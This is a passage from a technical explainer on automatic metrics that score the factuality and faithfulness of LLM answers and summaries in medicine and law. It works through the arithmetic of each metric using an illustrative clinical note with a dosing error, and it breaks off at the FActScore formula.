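# Automatic Factuality Metrics for LLM Answers and Summaries in Medicine and Law

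## What counts as a factual answer or summary in medicine and law

An automatic factuality metric is a program that scores how well a body of evidence supports the statements in a text. The text usually comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from vast amounts of writing to continue whatever a user types. People in medicine and law use LLMs to summarise long documents and answer questions, but the models sometimes produce fluent statements that are wrong.

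Factual errors in medicine and law can do real damage. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Ji, Lee and colleagues warn that a wrong instruction in a machine-translated medicine label could threaten a patient's life. Lawyers have been reprimanded for citing court cases that an AI service made up, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?*, their test of commercial legal research tools. Metrics let researchers estimate how common such errors are without asking a doctor or lawyer to read every output, but what a score means depends on the evidence behind it.

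### Three things to check a text against

A metric can compare a text with a source document, a reference answer or world knowledge. The source document is the trial report, patient record, bill or judgment that the text should be based on. The reference answer is one that a person wrote for the same task, and the metric treats it as correct. World knowledge in practice means some collection of encyclopaedia articles, textbooks, guidelines or statutes.

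The same sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a news article reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely within the year, although clinical trials have begun. A summary of the article reads, "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." This sentence fails the check against the source because the article never mentions China, but it passes the check against world knowledge because Chinese developers did begin trials in March 2020. The result of checking it against a reference summary depends on whether the writer of that summary mentioned China.

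In a contrasting legal example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, presented the "undue burden" test from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. But the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A program that compared the sentence only with *Reynolds* could pass it, but a check against current law would fail it. A reference answer from 2021 would have supported the sentence because it would predate *Dobbs*.

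Faithfulness means that a text's source document supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. Factuality means that the statements in a text are true, judged against world knowledge. The sentence about China is factual but unfaithful, and the sentence about *Casey* is faithful to its source but not factual. Sometimes an answer cannot be both. For example, if a lawyer's prompt misstates the law, an answer consistent with the prompt will be false. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off.

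Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every evaluation assumes a "reference world" and a rule for which evidence takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

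World knowledge is the hardest of these standards to define. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, limit it to undisputed facts that a reliable source can verify. This definition works for facts such as the year a regulator approved a vaccine, but it suits much of law less well. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that there may be no single "legal ground truth" once a question requires someone to interpret and reconcile rules. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues note in *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) that whether a legal statement holds also depends on the jurisdiction and the parties involved. Legal authority (which court ruled, and whether the ruling still binds) is a separate standard.

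### Hallucination, and two words that change meaning

Hallucination, in its broad sense, is generated content that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Researchers usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error misstates the source, such as when a summary says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 but the article says 2019. An extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain, as the sentence about China does.

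The distinction comes largely from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which three annotators marked unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. At least 73% of the summaries from each of four models contained unsupported words, as did 76.9% of those written by BBC journalists, mostly because the journalists added background from their own knowledge. By contrast, the annotators found that over 90% of the models' extrinsic errors (information absent from the article) were false. The four models are long obsolete, but the finding about the journalists still matters because it means that a human-written reference can itself be unfaithful to the source.

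Beyond the broad sense of "hallucination", papers define the word differently, and the choice of definition changes the reported numbers. Maynez and colleagues count a true statement that is missing from the source as a hallucination, though one they would accept in a good summary. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes as "unknown", which does not make the text hallucinated. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for extrinsic errors, so a medical summary that misstates its source contains an error but no hallucination. The paper sorts extrinsic errors into factual, nonfactual and outdated.

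Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support it. An answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is therefore a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Without a citation, the same answer is only "incomplete". *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024), which deals with machine-written legal analysis, uses a broader scheme of 14 categories that includes irrelevant and incoherent passages.

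Studies differ on how to classify a model's refusal to answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, counts refusals as hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues call most refusals incomplete. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the term "hallucination" to confident errors, which would exclude "I don't know". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A cautious model could therefore look much worse in one study than in another, even if it behaved the same way in both.

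"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also need care because papers define them differently. Dahl and colleagues use "intrinsic" for a conflict with the prompt and "extrinsic" for a conflict with either the training data or facts about the world, so a misstatement of the law is extrinsic even when there is no source document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as content that the input contradicts or does not support. This definition makes the sentence about China intrinsic, although Ziwei Ji also co-wrote the paper that classes it as extrinsic.

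Bang and colleagues also treat factuality as separate from hallucination. By their definition, a model does not hallucinate when it repeats something that its training data supported but that is no longer true. A model trained before *Casey* was overruled in 2022 could therefore keep applying it without being counted as hallucinating. For a lawyer this seems like the wrong result, and it is a good reason to check what a reported hallucination rate includes before comparing it with another.

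### The usual tasks

Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Walking a Tightrope*, tested models on six medical and legal datasets that are fairly typical of the field. Together with the other studies, they give the following range of tasks:

- Summarising trial reports: the model reads one or more clinical trials and writes what they show about a treatment.
- Summarising patient records: the model condenses the notes on one patient for a clinician.
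- Summarising bills: the model reduces draft legislation to a few sentences on what it would change.
- Summarising judgments: the model states the facts of a case, the court's decision and its reasons.
- Answering patients' questions: the model replies in its own words to a question of the kind people send to an online doctor.
- Answering legal questions: the model states or applies a rule, sometimes by choosing among given options.
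- Answering from retrieved documents: a search program first finds relevant texts, and the model then writes an answer from them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Researchers can check a summary against its source document, but a question often comes without one, so they check the answer against a reference answer or world knowledge instead. When a model answers from retrieved documents, the search may find the wrong text, the model may misread the right text, and the text may be out of date.

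### Why researchers automate the check, and why word overlap falls short

Checking such outputs by hand requires people who can read a trial report or a judgment critically, and their time is scarce and costly. Ramprasad and colleagues paid about $3,000 to have 100 summaries annotated. Magesh and colleagues had to submit more than 200 legal queries by hand through the vendors' websites and then assess each answer and its citations. This work has to be repeated for each new model, which a program can do in minutes.

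The oldest programs count shared words. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference translation. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then doubles the length of that series and divides by the total number of words in both texts.

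Suppose the reference reads "The drug reduced deaths in adults". The sentence "The drug increased deaths in adults" reverses the finding, yet it shares five words in order with the reference and scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. "Fewer adults died when given the medicine" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only one word in order and scores 2 × 1 / (6 + 7) = 0.15. BLEU's word-pair counts also rank the false sentence higher, because three of its five word pairs occur in the reference and none of the paraphrase's do. Neither this score nor BLEU measures whether a statement is true. Closeness to the reference is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness to the source when most references contain material that the source lacks, as with the BBC summaries.

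Researchers have nonetheless used ROUGE to decide which answers are hallucinations, often by labelling anything below 0.3 as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* tests that rule on trivia and search-engine questions. Three people graded 200 answers from a small 2024 model. They judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output). The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the 40% probably makes ROUGE look worse than it is on ordinary answers. Across the full datasets, ROUGE scores separated right from wrong answers, as labelled by the judge, better than BLEU scores did. The effect of length is more worrying for medicine and law, where answers are long, because answers of more than 100 tokens (words or word fragments)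 consistently scored below 0.3 whether they were right or wrong.

### How to read a correlation and a kappa

Researchers test whether a metric can be trusted by comparing its output with expert judgments. When both are scores or ranks, researchers usually calculate a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two order the same items. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from +1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order).

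*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova et al., 2023) compared six systems that write the conclusions of medical reviews. The table ranks them by ROUGE and by annotators' judgments of whether each summary matched the reference on patients, treatment and outcome.

| System | Rank by ROUGE | Rank by annotators | Squared difference |
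|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 58. For *n* items, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so here it is 1 − 348/210 = −0.66. The system that the annotators ranked last came second on ROUGE. With only six systems, one swap in the rankings can change the correlation a lot. If the human ranking is instead based on people's overall preferences between pairs of summaries, the correlation is 0.03.

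Individual summaries provide more data points, but the evidence from them is mixed. Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE and human judgments of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.43 for a program that does natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. But *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.59 between ROUGE and human ratings of factuality. Word overlap can evidently track factuality on some datasets, even though it would give 0.83 to the sentence that reverses the drug's effect. The correlation may arise because summaries that differ more from a good reference also tend to get more facts wrong.

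When a metric and a human both assign labels such as "sound" and "faulty", researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a doctor finds 10 of 100 summaries faulty, a metric that passes everything agrees with the doctor on 90. A second metric that flags 10 summaries, five of them correctly, also agrees on 90. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement for the first metric is 0.90, so its kappa is 0. For the second, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Pairs of human annotations can also have similar raw agreement but different kappas. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators agreed on fluency 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52, and on the direction of the treatment effect in the reference summaries 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

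A high average score does not show that a metric is useful. A metric that passes every answer produces a perfect average but doesn't help a doctor tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Halving all of a metric's scores would halve the average without changing its rank correlation with experts. Averages also vary with the choice of metric. Hung and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to one set of legal questions at 0.97 with UniEval and 0.64 with QAFactEval, and reported both as factuality. They also found that the response "Yes, No, Maybe" could earn a high score because part of it was correct.

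## Metrics that compare a text with its source or a reference answer

In the study by Hung and colleagues, UniEval and QAFactEval scored the same legal answers very differently because QAFactEval measures how well pairs of short answers match, while UniEval measures how strongly a language model favours the word "Yes" over the word "No". Researchers built most metrics of this kind to compare news summaries with their articles, but the source can also be a patient record or a judgment. If a reference answer is used in place of the source, the score measures agreement with that answer.

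An invented clinical note shows how the calculations differ. It has four sentences:

1. Mrs Lee, 71, came to the clinic with palpitations.
2. Dr Shah started metoprolol 25 mg twice daily.
3. She already takes losartan 50 mg once daily.
4. Dr Shah will see her again in 2 weeks.

The summary has three sentences, and its dose is ten times too high:

- Symptom sentence: Mrs Lee, 71, has palpitations.
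- Dose sentence: Dr Shah started metoprolol 250 mg twice daily.
- Follow-up sentence: She will return in 2 weeks.

All model outputs in this example are plausible values chosen to show the arithmetic, and nobody ran the metrics, but the type of error is real. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 12 metrics, cites a summary that gives an activist's age at death as 87, where the news article gives 92.

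### Questions and answers: QAFactEval and QuestEval

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a metric on this idea, and later metrics refine it. The version from Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, has four steps:

1. Select answers: a parser picks out the noun phrases in the summary.
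2. Generate questions: a language model writes a question to which each phrase is the answer, using the summary as context.
3. Answer from the source: another model answers each question from the source document or marks it unanswerable.
4. Compare: a model trained on 40,000 human judgments scores how closely the source's answer matches the phrase from the summary.

The program first drops any question that the answering model cannot answer from the summary itself, since the question is probably garbled. If the source cannot answer one of the remaining questions, that question scores zero. The final score is the average over questions. For the clinical note, four of the questions might go like this:

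| Phrase from the summary | Question | Answer from the note | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| palpitations | What does Mrs Lee have? | palpitations | 1.0 |
| Dr Shah | Who started metoprolol 250 mg twice daily? | Dr Shah | 1.0 |
| 250 mg | How much metoprolol did Dr Shah start? | 25 mg | 0.2 |
| 2 weeks | When will she return? | 2 weeks | 1.0 |

The average is 3.2/4 = 0.80, compared with 1.00 if the dose were right. QAFactEval therefore detects the error, but averaging over the correct answers reduces its effect on the score. In a longer summary with 20 questions, 19 of them answered perfectly, the same overdose would leave a score of 0.96.

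QAFactEval's question generator takes about 80% of its words from the text, so a wrong dose can end up in a question about something else, such as who started the drug. Nobody in the note started 250 mg, so the answering model might reasonably mark that question unanswerable. The same summary would then score 2.2/4 = 0.55. The model can also mark a question unanswerable by mistake when the summary is correct. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, a summary correctly says that a band will perform two shows, but the model marks "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, and the question scores zero.

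A metric's accuracy depends heavily on its components. Fabbri and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful texts that a metric passes and the share of unfaithful texts that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. Their best combination of components reached 77.5% on development data from news summaries. Selecting only named entities (such as people, places and organisations) cut this to 66.4%, probably because a summary contained only three of them on average, compared with more than ten noun phrases. Replacing the trained comparison with word overlap cut the original 77.5% to 71.7%.

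QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses word overlap and generates questions from both the source and the summary. Its precision half resembles QAFactEval in that it takes questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. Each comparison gets an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. "250 mg" and "25 mg" share the word "mg", so the wrong dose still scores 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. Precision for the four questions above is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

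The recall half takes questions from the source and measures whether the summary can answer them:

recall = sum of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) / sum of weights

Scialom and colleagues set the weights with a separate model, trained to predict which questions a human-written summary would answer. Suppose the note produces questions about the symptom (weight 0.9), the metoprolol dose (0.9), the losartan (0.4) and the follow-up (0.6). The summary omits the losartan, so the probability that it answers that question is 0.05, compared with 0.95 for each of the others. Recall is then 2.30/2.80 = 0.82. The dose question gets almost full credit even though the summary's answer is wrong, because recall depends only on whether the summary contains an answer.

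QuestEval's score is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.85 here. The same summary would score 0.90 with the correct dose, and 0.97 if it also mentioned losartan. With these weights, leaving out losartan lowers the score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 lost to the tenfold overdose.

Fabbri and colleagues object that QuestEval's use of questions from the source can conflate factual consistency with relevance. Scialom and colleagues' own results support the objection. On news summaries, the precision half alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.42 for the full metric. A clinician would want to know about omissions, but it seems better to report the two halves separately than to combine them in a score where one can hide the other.

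### A matrix of entailment scores: SummaC

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models failed because researchers applied models trained on pairs of single sentences to whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed its summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence. When the model instead compared individual sentences from the article and summary, the highest entailment score for that last sentence was 0.04.

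SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The result is a matrix with one row per source sentence and one column per summary sentence:

| Note sentence | Symptom sentence | Dose sentence | Follow-up sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came with palpitations | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Metoprolol 25 mg | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Losartan 50 mg | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
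| Seen again in 2 weeks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.97** | **0.06** | **0.95** |

The zero-shot form, SummaC-ZS, has no trained parameters of its own. For each summary sentence, it takes the highest value in the column, which is the strongest support from any source sentence, and then averages these values. The score in this example is (0.97 + 0.06 + 0.95)/3 = 0.66. With the correct dose, the middle value might be 0.98 and the score 0.97. A reader can also see from the columns that the dose sentence is the problem.

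SummaC-ZS bases each sentence's score on a single model output, which may be a fluke. The convolutional form, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column of entailment scores. It sorts them into 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, and counts the scores in each bin. A convolution layer then combines the counts into one score for the summary sentence, using a learned weight for each bin, and the program averages the sentence scores. With five bins instead of 50, the symptom column would become the counts 3, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the dose column 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. Weights that favour the top bins would give the dose sentence a lower score than the symptom sentence.

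Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 news examples, which included summaries with artificial errors. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of news summaries, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS. However, a low score from SummaC-Conv is harder to trace to a particular sentence in the source.

Both forms would catch the overdose only if the NLI model gives a low score to two sentences that share seven of their eight words. If the model output 0.90 for that pair instead of 0.06, SummaC-ZS would give the summary 0.94. The model's score depends partly on its training data. Laban and colleagues' default model was trained partly on VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions in which one version of a sentence supports a claim and a slightly different version refutes it. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised SummaC-Conv's accuracy from 73.0% to 74.4%.

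Comparing single sentences also creates false alarms. "She takes metoprolol and losartan" is faithful to the clinical note, but no single sentence in the note entails it. When Laban and colleagues tested blocks of two source sentences, accuracy barely changed (74.7%), so these false alarms may be uncommon in short news summaries. They're probably more common in summaries of patient records, where one sentence often draws on several entries.

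### Trained checkers: AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with a longer passage. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the method. The program splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. A model then estimates the probability that each chunk supports, or "aligns with", each sentence. As in SummaC-ZS, the program takes the highest probability for each sentence and averages these values. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification.

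The clinical note fits into one chunk. If the three sentences score 0.98, 0.15 and 0.96, AlignScore is 0.70. It would be about 0.97 if the dose were correct. The sentence about metoprolol and losartan should now pass, because both drugs appear in the same chunk.

However, AlignScore can be erratic with numbers. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi gave it a passage saying that a mountain range reaches about 2,000 ft. The claim "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but "2000 ft", without the comma, scored 0.02. A summary that wrote "1000 mg" where the note had "1,000 mg" might therefore look like it contained a dosing error. The researchers retrained a similar model on about a tenth as much data, adding examples with reworded and altered names and numbers. This model gave "2000 ft" a score of 0.86.

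MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically to check one sentence against one document. *MiniCheck* is also the title of the paper that introduced it, and *MiniCheck* (2024) explains how its developers made the training data:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic claims. "Dr Shah started metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" might give one about the dose and one about the frequency.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
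3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences. This document and the original claim form a "supported" example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If another check confirms that the support is gone, the new document and the claim form an "unsupported" example.

A second procedure does something similar with real documents by deleting their sentences one at a time. The supported and unsupported documents are nearly identical, so the model has to learn that one missing detail can make a whole sentence unsupported. This is useful for the dose sentence, where only one number is wrong.

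MiniCheck outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each sentence-document pair. If there are several documents, it takes the sentence's highest score. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. In the example, the symptom and follow-up sentences would pass and the dose sentence would fail. The label doesn't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors, because the training data put contradicted and unmentioned claims in the same class. A wrong dose and an invented allergy would both be labeled "unsupported".

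The largest version of MiniCheck in the paper has 770 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most LLMs. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7% on ten datasets, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for the early-2024 version of GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. A metric with a balanced accuracy of about 75% still gets roughly a quarter of cases wrong if faithful and unfaithful texts are equally common.

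### Likelihood and yes/no questions: BARTScore and UniEval

BARTScore doesn't look for supporting evidence at all. It measures how predictable the summary is, given the source. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use BART, a language model that takes in one text and generates another. They feed it the source and then work through the summary token by token, recording the probability that BART assigns to each token given the source and the tokens before it. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score as an average:

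BARTScore = (1/*m*) × sum of log *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens, source), for *t* = 1 to *m*

Suppose each of the eight words in the dose sentence is one token, and BART gives each a probability of 0.6 when the dose is right. The average natural logarithm of these probabilities is −0.51. If "250" has a probability of only 0.01, because the note says "25", the average falls to −1.02. The error therefore lowers BARTScore, but two features of the formula make the score a weak signal of such errors.

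A single improbable token affects the score less in a longer summary. In a summary of 100 tokens, the same improbable number would lower the score by only 0.04. BART also gives low probabilities to correct but unusual wording. A faithful paraphrase whose words have a typical probability of 0.3 scores −1.20, which is worse than the overdose. All tokens count equally, so a surprising adjective can lower the score as much as a wrong dose. Yuan and colleagues tried other weights, such as ignoring common words, but none worked better.

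BARTScore can be calculated in different directions. The probability of the summary given the source measures faithfulness. To compare an answer with a reference answer, a researcher can calculate the probability of the answer given the reference (precision), the probability of the reference given the answer (recall), or the average of the two scores. The version of BART also affects the result. When Yuan and colleagues used BARTScore to choose between a correct and an incorrect summary sentence, ordinary BART was right 68% of the time. A version trained further on news summaries was right 84% of the time, about the same as people. That gain may not carry over to clinical notes.

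UniEval turns evaluation into yes/no questions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, trained one model to score a summary on four qualities: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For coherence, the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and each of the other qualities has its own question. The score is

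P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

where P is the probability that the model produces that word. Only consistency concerns agreement with the source. The program calculates it for each sentence separately and averages the results.

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48 for the dose sentence, that sentence scores 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20. If the other two sentences score 0.95 and 0.93, the summary's consistency score is the mean, 0.69. The dose sentence could plausibly score low because Zhong and colleagues made the inconsistent summaries in their training data by editing numbers, swapping names, substituting antonyms and cutting parts of sentences.

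Averaging all four UniEval scores could hide the error. "Dr Shah started metoprolol 250 mg twice daily" is fluent and relevant, so the average would probably still be high. Researchers who report a UniEval score as a measure of factuality should state that they used only the consistency score.

### Names and numbers: NEPrec and NumPrec

Some checks need no trained model of meaning. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement Summarization* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) applies two of them to summaries of court judgments, where dates, sums of money and statute numbers are important. NumPrec is the share of numbers in the summary that also appear in the source. NEPrec is the same share for named entities, such as people and organisations.

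The summary of the clinical note contains the numbers 71, 250 and 2. The note contains 71 and 2 but not 250, so NumPrec is 2/3 = 0.67. Calculating this requires no assumed model outputs. Unlike BARTScore, it also shows directly which number is faulty.

But NumPrec only checks whether a number occurs somewhere in the source. If the summary had said "metoprolol 50 mg", NumPrec would be 1.00, because 50 appears in the note as the dose of losartan. Chance matches like this are more likely in long documents, such as judgments, which may contain hundreds of dates and section numbers. NumPrec can also produce false alarms, for example if the source says "two weeks", the summary says "2 weeks" and the program doesn't convert words into digits.

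NEPrec would probably miss the overdose, because Mrs Lee and Dr Shah both appear in the note and the score would be 1.00. Deroy and colleagues point out that NEPrec's accuracy depends on the software that finds the entities. Some software also labels quantities and dates as entities, and NEPrec would fall if the software labelled "250 mg" as one. In law, a summary that swapped the appellant and the respondent would still have a perfect NEPrec, even though it reversed the outcome of the case.

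Both checks are most useful for finding numbers and names that a model has made up. They can't detect when a summary has attached a real number to the wrong thing.

### Scoring long records and judgments

The UK Supreme Court judgments that Deroy and colleagues used for testing averaged about 14,500 words, which is far more than many of these metrics can take in at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, handle this with a retrieval method from Bishop and colleagues (2024). It lets any metric *M* work on a long source in five steps:

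1. Convert every sentence in the source and the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence *s*, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. Widen each of these source sentences by a window of *w* sentences on either side. This gives *K* snippets of up to 2*w* + 1 sentences each.
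4. Run the metric on *s* and each snippet, and keep the best result: score(*s*) = max of *M*(*s*, snippet *k*), for *k* = 1 to *K*.
5. Average over the *m* sentences of the summary: total = (score(*s*₁) + … + score(*s*ₘ)) / *m*.

With *K* = 2 and *w* = 1, the two sentences in the clinical note closest to the dose sentence are probably those about metoprolol and losartan. Adding one sentence on each side of them gives two snippets, note sentences 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. If the metric returns 0.06 and 0.05 for these snippets, the dose sentence scores 0.06.

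Each step can introduce an error unrelated to the metric itself. If the search misses the relevant passage, a faithful sentence looks unsupported. The evidence may also be spread over distant parts of the document, so no single snippet contains all of it. A wider window helps only if the pieces are close together.

Taking the maximum creates the opposite risk, because one supporting passage is enough for a high score even if another passage contradicts it. Judgments often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. Suppose a court writes "The appellant submits that the contract is void" and, 40 pages later, rules that the contract is valid. A summary that says "The contract is void" closely matches the earlier passage, and a metric that does not account for the words "the appellant submits that" would score it highly. Patient records have the same problem when a later entry corrects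 an earlier one. SummaC-ZS, AlignScore and MiniCheck (when it checks several documents) share this risk because they also take a maximum.

### What the scales mean

The metrics put the same overdose in quite different places on their scales:

| Metric | Range | What the number is | Correct dose | 250 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0 to 1 in its examples | Average match between answers | 1.00 | 0.80 |
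| QuestEval | 0 to 1 | Harmonic mean of answer overlap and coverage | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0 to 1 | Average of the best entailment probabilities | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| AlignScore | 0 to 1 | Average of the best alignment probabilities | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| MiniCheck | 0 to 1 per sentence, cut at 0.5 | Supported or unsupported | 3 of 3 pass | 2 of 3 pass |
| BARTScore (dose sentence only) | Minus infinity to 0 | Average log-probability per token | −0.51 | −1.02 |
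| UniEval consistency | 0 to 1 | Average relative probability of "Yes" | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| NumPrec | 0 to 1 | Share of numbers found in the source | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| NEPrec | 0 to 1 | Share of names found in the source | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fabbri and colleagues say QAFactEval's answer comparison gives a score from 1 to 5, but the values in their examples lie between 0 and 1. Anyone who reads a QAFactEval score in another study should check which scale it uses.

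A score of 0.6 on most of these metrics does not mean that 60% of the statements are true. A SummaC-ZS score of 0.6 could come from three sentences that each score 0.60, so that support for all of them is uncertain. It could also come from scores of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.01, where two sentences are probably supported and one has no support. A QuestEval score of 0.6 could belong to a summary that has no errors but leaves out a lot. All the metrics that use the source measure faithfulness to it, so they don't penalize a summary for accurately copying a mistake in the note.

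Some of these scores are proportions, but few are proportions of statements. NumPrec is a proportion of numbers. The proportion of sentences that MiniCheck passes is closer, but a sentence with four correct details and one wrong one fails as a whole. FActScore comes closest because it splits a text into atomic claims before checking them.

BARTScore has no natural zero point, and its values depend on the wording and on the version of BART. Mujahid and colleagues exponentiate it to get a scale from 0 to 1, which turns −0.51 into 0.60 and −1.02 into 0.36. The 0.60 is the typical probability BART assigns to a word in an entirely correct sentence. Honovich and colleagues also rescale metrics that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to plot together but doesn't give them a common meaning.

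Metrics can give the same summary very different scores. Zhong and colleagues compared several metrics on one poor summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane. Experts rated the summary's consistency at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while UniEval gave it 0.41 and another metric designed to measure consistency gave it 0.87.

Turning a score into a decision about a text requires a cut-off. Laban and colleagues chose a separate one for each dataset, using human-labelled summaries. *MiniCheck* argues for a fixed cut-off of 0.5, since users often have no labelled examples and most checkers give scores near 0 or 1. That cut-off works for single sentences but not for averages over a whole summary. The summary with the overdose would pass it on every metric in the table that scores whole summaries from 0 to 1.

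Honovich and colleagues add that a high correlation between a metric and human judgments of whole systems is weak evidence that the metric sorts individual texts well. They therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A clinician checking one summary may find the lowest sentence score more useful than any average. In the SummaC-ZS example, the lowest score is 0.06, for the sentence with the wrong dose.

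## Metrics that split a text into claims and check each one

Scoring whole sentences is often too coarse, because one sentence can mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Decompose-then-verify metrics therefore split the text into atomic claims and report the share that the evidence supports. FActScore, the best known of these metrics, was tested mainly on biographies, but later medical metrics use the same design.

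### How FActScore works

The automatic version has four steps:

1. Split the text: the program divides the text into sentences, and an LLM breaks each sentence into atomic claims, following examples in its prompt.
2. Retrieve passages: for each claim, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the Wikipedia article on the person. Each passage has up to 256 tokens.
3. Label the claim: an LLM reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". A claim labelled "True" counts as supported.
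4. Average: the program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

For an answer *y* with *n* atomic claims, the score is

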